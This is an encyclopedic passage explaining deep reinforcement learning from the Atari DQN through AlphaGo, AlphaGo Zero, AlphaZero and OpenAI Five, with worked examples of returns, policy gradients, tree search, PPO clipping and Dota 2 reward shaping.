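# Deep reinforcement learning successes as the expected template for general AI, 2016 to 2019

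## Reinforcement learning and its state before AlphaGo

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing. Deep RL stores what the program learns in neural networks. Between 2016 and 2019, deep RL produced programs that played Go, chess and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at or near the level of human champions. Most came from Google-owned DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. Many researchers came to expect that the same kind of training would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. But most human purposes, unlike games, have no built-in score to use as a reward, which led to research on learning rewards from people.

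### The loop, the return and the value function

RL treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a Go board, a video game or the simulated body of a robot. *Tutorial*, a set of 2016 conference slides by David Silver, the DeepMind researcher who led the AlphaGo project, breaks the exchange into time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward and takes an action. The environment receives the action, changes, and sends back the next observation and reward. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the game is over. An observation can leave out important information. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

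The reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the policy, usually written $\pi$, maps what the agent observes to what it does. A policy may always give the same action for the same observation, or it may give probabilities from which the agent draws an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial for newcomers, describes the whole problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the reward added up over time. Because the return includes later rewards, an agent can do better by giving up some reward now for more later, as a chess player does when sacrificing a pawn to win a queen.

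Most versions of the return count later rewards for less. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $T$ for the last step and $\gamma$ (gamma) for a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

OpenAI's tutorial justifies discounting future rewards on the grounds that cash now is better than cash later, and that an infinite sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value unless the later terms shrink. Stanford's course notes *0. RL Basics* give a rule of thumb that the agent's effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

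Silver's slides mention a maze game, Labyrinth, in which an apple is worth 1 point and escape is worth 10. Suppose an agent in such a maze turns left at a fork, picks up an apple, crosses an empty stretch of corridor and then reaches the exit. The three rewards are 1, 0 and 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is $1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 10 = 3.5$, because the exit loses three quarters of its value in two steps. If the exit were ten steps away, its 10 points would count for about 3.5 at the higher discount factor and about 0.01 at the lower one, where an apple within immediate reach would be worth far more than escape.

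A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given situation $s$ if it goes on following its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

If the right-hand turn also has an apple, followed by a dead end, its rewards are 1, 0 and 0 and its return is 1. For an agent that tosses a fair coin at the fork, the value there is $0.5 \times 9.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.05$, taking $\gamma = 0.9$. The value at each step equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the following step. On the left, for example, the return after the apple is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the return at the fork is $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. This relation, called the Bellman equation, lets a program correct its estimate at one step from its estimate at the next, without waiting for the episode to finish.

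### How a reward changes behaviour

In deep RL a neural network with parameters $\theta$ can represent the policy. A policy-gradient method lets the agent act for a while and then adjusts the parameters according to what came of it. In its simplest form the adjustment for one action $a_t$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R_t\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient term makes the action just taken more likely. The return scales the move, and $\alpha$ is a small step size.

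In the fork example, suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, this is the fair coin. The agent turns left and collects its 9.1. The gradient term is 0.5, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the parameter rises by $0.1 \times 9.1 \times 0.5 = 0.455$, and the probability of turning left goes from 50% to about 61%. The program was never told that left was correct, and the update made that choice more likely because a large reward followed it.

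If the agent happens to turn right, its return of 1 is poor but still positive, so the same formula makes the dead end slightly more likely, at about 51%. Over many episodes the larger updates towards left prevail, but the learning is noisy. OpenAI's *Part 3* explains the standard fix, which is to subtract a baseline, most often the value function. After subtracting the fork's value of 5.05, the left turn has a weight of +4.05 and the right turn a weight of −4.05, so either experience moves the policy to about 55% in favour of left. OpenAI also credits an action only with the rewards that come after it, because the apple at the fork doesn't measure how well the agent then walked down the corridor.

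Even so, the method needs a great many attempts. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes a simulated humanoid rewarded for its forward speed. Early on, the best attempt in a batch may be a forward fall, which the update then encourages. Similarly, if a robot earns reward only for a folded jacket and one attempt in the batch succeeds, all the others receive the same low score, including those that got halfway.

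### Copying people, learning from reward, looking ahead

A program can also learn by imitation, which uses a record of what people did in each situation to train the policy to give those actions a high probability. The update is similar to the one above. The Stanford slides describe the policy gradient as the imitation gradient "weighted by reward", but computed from the agent's own actions. Imitation is simple and stable, but the slides list among its drawbacks that the policy cannot outperform the demonstrator and does not improve with practice. Learning from reward avoids these limits, at least in principle, but the agent makes many mistakes over a long period before it performs well.

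A program that has the exact rules of a game can use search to work out what would follow from each move before making one, without examples or training. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. The design worked less well for Go. The first large improvement in Go programs came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play with some randomness, whereas older programs tried to examine every move. Go programs then stalled for years at the level of a strong amateur, and according to Plaat, experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years off. AlphaGo would combine human examples, reward and search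 in one program.

In two-player games, an agent can also gain experience through self-play, in which it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This provides an unlimited supply of games against opponents that improve as the agent does. Self-play differs from training from scratch, which means starting from random parameters and never imitating human data. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, for example, used self-play but was first trained on human games.

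### From backgammon to Atari

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had already combined RL, a neural network and self-play in the 1990s, reaching a superhuman level at backgammon. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the disappointing results that followed. The same method did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push the program into varied positions and make the value function smooth. Theorists also showed that Q-learning, a common RL method, could diverge when a neural network held the estimates, meaning that the estimates grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field went back to simpler, linear estimates. Plaat remembers students whose theses confirmed that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games.

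DeepMind's Atari agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, reversed that judgement. It took in the last four frames of an Atari 2600 game, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and estimated the return that would follow each joystick action. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose at random to explore. The reward was the change in the game's score. After each step, training used the Bellman equation to move the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Because successive frames are so similar, training on them in order could make the estimates diverge, so the program stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. Google Research's own account, *From Pixels to Actions*, reports that performance deteriorated severely without this replay. The 2013 version played seven games, beating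 all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015 by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, reported that the same design with the same settings had learned 49 games and achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

Although the design was the same for every game, the researchers trained a new network from random weights each time, so no skill carried over from boxing to car racing. Each network had about 38 days' worth of play, while the human tester had roughly two hours of practice per game. The number of games counted as "human-level" also depended on the threshold used. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post on DeepMind's site, puts the agent at human level in almost half of the games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and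 send the ball round the back. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must plan a long way ahead, it did no better than random button-pressing. Later variants made progress even on that game, according to Silver, and a single network could by then learn several games at once.

### The four parts of the template

Silver's slides from the same year contain the line "RL + DL = general intelligence", where DL stands for deep learning. DQN already had all four parts of the approach behind that equation.

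The first is an agent that acts. DQN's output is a move with consequences, and a mistake now can cost points a thousand frames later. A program that labels photographs faces nothing of the kind. Next comes a numerical reward, which the Atari games supplied ready-made in the form of a score, so the researchers did not have to decide what counted as playing well. (They did clip every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 during training, which made learning steadier across games but hid the difference between a large prize and a small one.)

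The third part is experience that is easy to generate. In an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, an agent can lose any number of times, and Mnih and colleagues note that advancing the game by a step took much less computation than choosing an action. A simulator or self-play can generate experience as fast as the hardware allows. A kitchen robot could not practice as freely for 38 days, because its mistakes would break dishes.

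Progress before AlphaGo depended partly on computing power. Plaat credits the 2013 breakthrough to graphics processors, which made it practical to train the network. DeepMind soon spread the training over many machines with a system named Gorila, which according to Silver cut the time about tenfold. But better methods also mattered, since DeepMind's A3C got better results than Gorila with a fraction of the resources.

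The main systems of the next four years appeared in this order:

- March 2016: AlphaGo (DeepMind) plays Lee Sedol at Go in Seoul.
- May 2017: a later version of AlphaGo plays Ke Jie in China.
- October 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained from scratch.
- December 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaZero, for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).
- June 2018: OpenAI presents OpenAI Five, for the team video game Dota 2.
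- January 2019: DeepMind presents AlphaStar, for the strategy video game StarCraft II.

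## Search and self-play: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That allows roughly $250^{150}$ possible sequences of play, a number with 360 digits, so no program can try them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that searches only a small part of this space. It tries fewer moves in each position because a policy selects the promising ones, and it searches less far ahead because a value function evaluates positions without playing them to the end.

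### Training AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer neural network to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. The input was 48 grids. Some marked the stones, and others gave facts that the researchers had computed in advance, such as how many stones a move would capture. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

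The researchers also trained a cruder policy that looked only at small patterns of stones. It matched the human move 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network, which was fast enough to play out whole games during a search.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. The policy-gradient update made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, although Pachi ran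 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

Finally, the researchers trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. They first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then used the policy networks to generate over 30 million games and trained it on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by the finished network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

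### How the search chooses a move

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves and replies. For each move $a$ in the tree, AlphaGo keeps a visit count $N(a)$, an average value $Q(a)$ of the positions the search has reached through it, and a prior probability $P(a)$ from the policy network.

The program runs thousands of simulations. Each one starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The value network evaluates the position there, and the fast, crude policy plays both sides from that position to the end of the game, which is called a rollout. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update $Q$ for every move along the path. Once simulations have visited a move at the edge more than 40 times, the program adds the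 resulting position to the tree, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves available there.

The score that decides which move to follow is

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where the sum counts the visits to all the moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for exploration, which is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and shrinks as the search visits them. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus, and DeepMind used $c = 5$ in AlphaGo's first match against a professional.

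Take $c = 1$ and suppose that the program has made 100 visits in total. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a prior of 0.4 and 60 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a prior of 0.3 and 20 visits. The scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.50 + 0.4 \times \frac{10}{61} \approx 0.566 \qquad \text{B: } 0.45 + 0.3 \times \frac{10}{21} \approx 0.593$$

The next simulation goes to B, even though A has the better average, because the program has explored B much less. If B's average stays at 0.45, its bonus falls with every visit, and after six more visits A's total is higher again, at about 0.568 to 0.564. But if the search finds strong continuations after B, B's average rises and the search keeps simulating it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, since a few outlier evaluations can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

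Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and having the variants play each other. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The full program, running on a single machine, was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the rollouts. The policy network playing alone, with no search, was rated 1,517. A large part of AlphaGo's strength came from looking ahead during the game, which it could do only because it had the rules.

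Surprisingly, AlphaGo's search worked better with the move probabilities of the network trained to imitate humans, even though the policy network trained by RL was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human choices spread over a range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one. The finished program therefore used the imitation network to propose moves, and RL contributed through the value network, which had learned from the stronger policy's games.

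### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs across many machines, played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had been European champion for the previous three years. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which had no main thinking time and gave each player only three 30-second periods. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its networks were better at selecting and assessing them.

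Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. For their match in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind prepared a new version of AlphaGo, similar in design, that ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaGo won 4–1. In the fourth game it was ahead until Lee's 78th move, after which it played badly and eventually resigned. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that the networks had not predicted Lee's move, so they guided the search badly afterwards. The game was an early sign of blind spots in such programs, and other researchers later beat superhuman Go programs by training opponents to exploit these blind spots.

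An improved version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around the start of 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning without human games

AlphaGo Master still used human games in its training. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which trained without them. Silver and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in the announcement on the company's site (2017) that for some problems expert knowledge is too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) added that human examples may limit a program's strength.

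AlphaGo Zero has one network instead of separate policy and value networks. Its input is the raw board with its recent history, without the extra features that AlphaGo used. The network outputs a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for each move and a value $v$ that predicts the result, with −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program also drops the rollouts, so the search relies entirely on the network to evaluate positions.

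The main new idea in AlphaGo Zero was to use the search to train the network. For AlphaGo, DeepMind had trained the networks first and added the search afterwards. AlphaGo Zero starts with random parameters and plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The visit counts from each search give move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, that are usually better than the network's own because the search has looked ahead. The program picks its move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and records the position. At the end of the game, it also records the winner as $z$, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.

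Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those of the search and its prediction comes closer to the actual result. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network a better target. (The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later pointed to this loop as an illustration of amplification, a proposal he had already made for training systems on tasks that people find hard to judge.) The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

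$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second is smallest when the network gives the same probabilities as the search. The last discourages large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting. Its constant $c$ is unrelated to the one in the search rule.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It predicts a value of 0.2, a slight advantage. The search spends 400 simulations on the first move, 1,000 on the second and 200 on the third, so its probabilities are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The player to move goes on to win. The first term of the loss is then $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$ and the second is about 1.13. Training raises the predicted value and shifts probability from the first move to the second. If the network matched the search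 exactly, the second term would fall to about 0.90, its minimum for this position. The search gives the network a target probability for every legal move in each position, whereas the policy-gradient stage of the original AlphaGo judged moves only by the final result.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours DeepMind had the two programs play 100 games under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100. It used 4 TPUs on one machine, while the older program used 48.

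Silver and colleagues report that three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, influence and territory. It rediscovered common corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred some that were previously unknown. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

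For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. This is fairly direct evidence that imitation had been holding the program back. The 100–0 result is harder to interpret, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than the version that beat Lee. In a separate test of networks trained on the same data, a more modern layer design added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

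AlphaGo Master helps to separate these causes, because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human data and hand-designed features. Its rating was 4,858, which was 1,119 points above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, gained another 327 points to reach 5,185 and beat Master 89–11. So human data turned out to be unnecessary in Go, but removing it was not the main reason for the progress since 2016.

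Search still mattered a great deal. When the 40-day version's network played its most probable move without search, it had a rating of 3,055, over 2,000 points below the complete program and slightly below the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui.

### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, cautioned that AlphaGo Zero might still depend on what its programmers knew about building machines for games like Go. He wanted to see the method work in other domains. Some of this knowledge was easy to identify. For example, a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, and DeepMind had used this to get eight training positions from each one. Go also suits the kind of network that AlphaGo used, because the same local rules apply all over the board. In chess, by contrast, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board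 in one move.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero does not use the symmetries of the board, and it predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi games can end in draws. AlphaGo Zero had generated its training games with its best version, which it replaced only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero instead updates a single network continually. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random exploration, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

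AlphaZero played 100-game matches against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs for chess and shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The programs had one minute per move.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
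| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure newspapers repeated widely. Training was this fast because DeepMind used an unusual amount of hardware, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games and 64 newer ones training the network. A single TPU would need about five years to generate the games for the full nine-hour chess run. AlphaZero used only four TPUs in its matches.

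The chess result was also surprising because AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, and earlier chess programs based on that method had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search. The strongest programs had used alpha-beta search for decades. It examines enormous numbers of positions and discards lines it can prove to be worse than another. Stockfish, which used alpha-beta search, examined about 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search works well with a neural network because it averages many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search takes the best line for each side, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move.

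AlphaZero's learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, as it had with the Atari agent. Plaat points out that a network trained for shogi or chess cannot play Go well.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Many chess players admired AlphaZero's games, but some objected to the conditions of the match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, called the settings strange. Stockfish can spend extra time on critical positions, but the fixed limit of one minute per move prevented this. Its hash table, the memory where it keeps positions it has already analysed, was only 1 gigabyte, which Romstad considered far too small for a program running 64 search threads. The version of Stockfish was also a year old. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the difference in hardware, and others noted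 that Stockfish played without its usual library of opening moves.

AlphaZero's unbeaten result also depended on the starting position. In 1,200 further games that began from popular human openings, it won 290 and lost 24.

DeepMind answered most of the criticism in the final paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish now had 44 processor cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table and tables of perfect endgame play. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. With draws counted as half a point, its score fell from 64% in the first match to about 57%. Romstad was right that fairer conditions would bring more draws, but AlphaZero remained clearly ahead.

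The hardware still differed, since AlphaZero had four TPUs in addition to the same number of processor cores as Stockfish. An equal match is hard to define because Stockfish could not use such chips at that time. Stockfish had also improved during 2018, and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, thought its newest version would probably beat AlphaZero under tournament conditions. These objections affect which program was the best at chess in a given month, but not the finding that a program could reach that level from random play in less than a day, without any human games.

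### What the method requires

AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it needed the exact rules of the game so that its search could determine what position follows each move, whether the game is over and who has won. Silver and colleagues list this perfect knowledge of the rules among the few kinds of domain knowledge they gave the program. A business negotiator or a kitchen robot has no such exact rules for working out the consequences of an action before taking it.

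The search also relies on perfect information, meaning both players can see the complete state of the game. In poker the opponent's cards are hidden, so the program would not know which position to search from. The original AlphaGo work also assumed that chance plays no part and that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

A third requirement is a practically unlimited supply of simulated games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

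Finally, every game has to end in an indisputable result, because all the learning depends on it. Even in board games, DeepMind had to settle a few details. It counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws, and scored Go under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply without human judgement. These were small decisions, since the rules of each game already defined a win.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned its own model of how moves change a game and used it to plan, so its search no longer had to be given the exact rules. It played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, but it still learned from the games' rewards and very large amounts of simulated play.

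## Self-play at large scale in video games: OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, each with a base in one corner of a square map. Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Players earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, which are small computer-controlled soldiers, and use both to strengthen their heroes. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and can command hundreds of units, playing as one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes StarCraft as a challenge AI researchers had agreed on after programs mastered simpler games.

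### What the video games add to board games

AlphaZero could see the whole board, but a Dota 2 player sees only the area around the team's own units and buildings. The player has to guess where the hidden enemy heroes are and what they plan to do. StarCraft II also hides whatever the player's units cannot see.

Dota 2 and StarCraft II both run in real time. Dota 2 advances at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports roughly 20,000 decisions per game, over a hundred times as many as in Go. Most of these decisions have little effect on their own, but some strategies take a whole game to produce results. A StarCraft II game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft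 II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), the main paper on AlphaStar.

Both games also offer far more actions than Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn. OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions per step on average, depending on the hero. In StarCraft II, an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that this gives about $10^{26}$ possibilities at each step.

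OpenAI Five uses a neural network to go directly from what it has observed to an action, without searching ahead. Searching would be slow in Dota, whose rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI (2018) notes that computing one step takes milliseconds, compared with nanoseconds in chess or Go. Both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar use a type of network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from one step to the next. This lets OpenAI Five take account of an enemy hero that disappeared from view ten seconds ago.

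Both programs received data about the game instead of the images on the screen. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, including the position and health of every visible unit. OpenAI wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and producing images for all the training games would have multiplied the computing power needed.

### Proximal Policy Optimization

OpenAI trained the program with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced PPO as a simpler and more stable policy-gradient method. The Dota team also considered Q-learning and evolutionary methods, but PPO was the first to make progress.

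A basic policy-gradient method collects a batch of experience, makes one update and discards the batch. Making many updates from the same batch would use the data more fully, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. The data came from the old policy, and they become a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently. PPO gets round this by removing the incentive for large changes. It repeats four steps:

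1. Copies of the current policy play for a fixed number of steps, and the program records what they observed, what they did and what reward they received.
2. For each action, the program estimates the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted.
3. The program makes several passes over the data, adjusting the policy to increase the objective below and the value function to predict returns more accurately.
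4. The updated policy becomes the current one and collects a new batch.

The objective compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

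The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$, which OpenAI Five also used.

In the earlier maze example, the agent at the fork turns left with a probability of 50%, and the left turn had an advantage of +4.05. If an update raises the probability to 60%, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective is $1.2 \times 4.05 = 4.86$. At 70% the ratio is 1.4, but the objective is still 4.86 because it uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. This example therefore stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 60%. The next batch starts from 60%, so the limit is then 72%.

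The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. The right turn had an advantage of −4.05. Suppose other examples in the batch raise its probability to 70%. The unclipped term is $1.4 \times (-4.05) = -5.67$ and the clipped term is −4.86. The minimum is −5.67, so the example still pushes the probability back down. PPO therefore ignores large changes when they seem to improve the result, but counts them in full when they make it worse.

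Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, mostly because it scored very badly on one task.

In Dota 2, however, Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of training, so they supplied enough new games to use each sample only about once. PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms for learning from an agent's own current behaviour, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents PPO as the background for newer methods.

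### How OpenAI Five learned from self-play

OpenAI Five started with random parameters, and in its first games the heroes wandered around the map. After several hours of training they collected gold from creeps and fought over the middle of the map, and after several days they used basic human strategies. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes, with no communication channel between them.

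The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. If it had played only the latest version, it could have forgotten how to counter strategies that this version no longer used. Each earlier version had a score that determined how often it appeared as an opponent. The score fell whenever the current program beat that version, so the program played fewer games against versions it could already beat.

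Self-play on its own did not produce enough variety. In March 2017 an early agent for the one-against-one version of Dota 2 could beat other programs but not people. It began beating people after OpenAI randomised the health, speed and starting level of the units during training. Roshan, a powerful creature that gives a valuable reward when killed, posed a similar problem. Early in training he always won, so the agent learned to keep its heroes away and would have continued to do so even after they became strong enough to kill him. OpenAI gave him a random amount of health in each game, which sometimes made him easy to beat.

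Rules written by the researchers, rather than the network, determined which items the heroes bought, in what order they improved their abilities, and how the courier delivered items from the shop. The program did not imitate human play, but OpenAI used records of human games to vary the items that heroes bought during training.

### The shaped reward and team spirit

The purpose of training was to win, but a win comes after about 20,000 decisions, and it is hard to tell which of them helped. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps. Members of the team wrote it at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. These are some of the entries:

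| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | +4.5 | Each hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | +0.002 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

OpenAI penalized killing an enemy because a kill also earns rewards for gold and experience, and it considered the total too high without a penalty. If a kill brings 300 units of each, the hero receives $1.8 + 0.6 - 0.6 = 1.8$ instead of 2.4.

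OpenAI adjusted these numbers in two ways. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that the two teams could not both gain by cooperating. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that the last phase would otherwise dominate the learning. After 40 minutes, a third-tier tower is worth about 0.6, while winning is still worth 5.

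A further setting, called team spirit, determined how much the heroes shared. If hero $i$ earns $h_i$ and the average for the team is $\bar{h}$, the hero's final reward is

$$(1-\tau)\,h_i + \tau\,\bar{h}$$

where $\tau$ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose that one hero earns the 1.8 points for a kill and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.36. With a team spirit of 0, the first hero keeps all 1.8. With a team spirit of 0.3, it receives about 1.37 and the others about 0.11 each. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive 0.36. OpenAI started low, so that each hero could first learn which of its own actions worked, and raised the value to 1 by the end of training.

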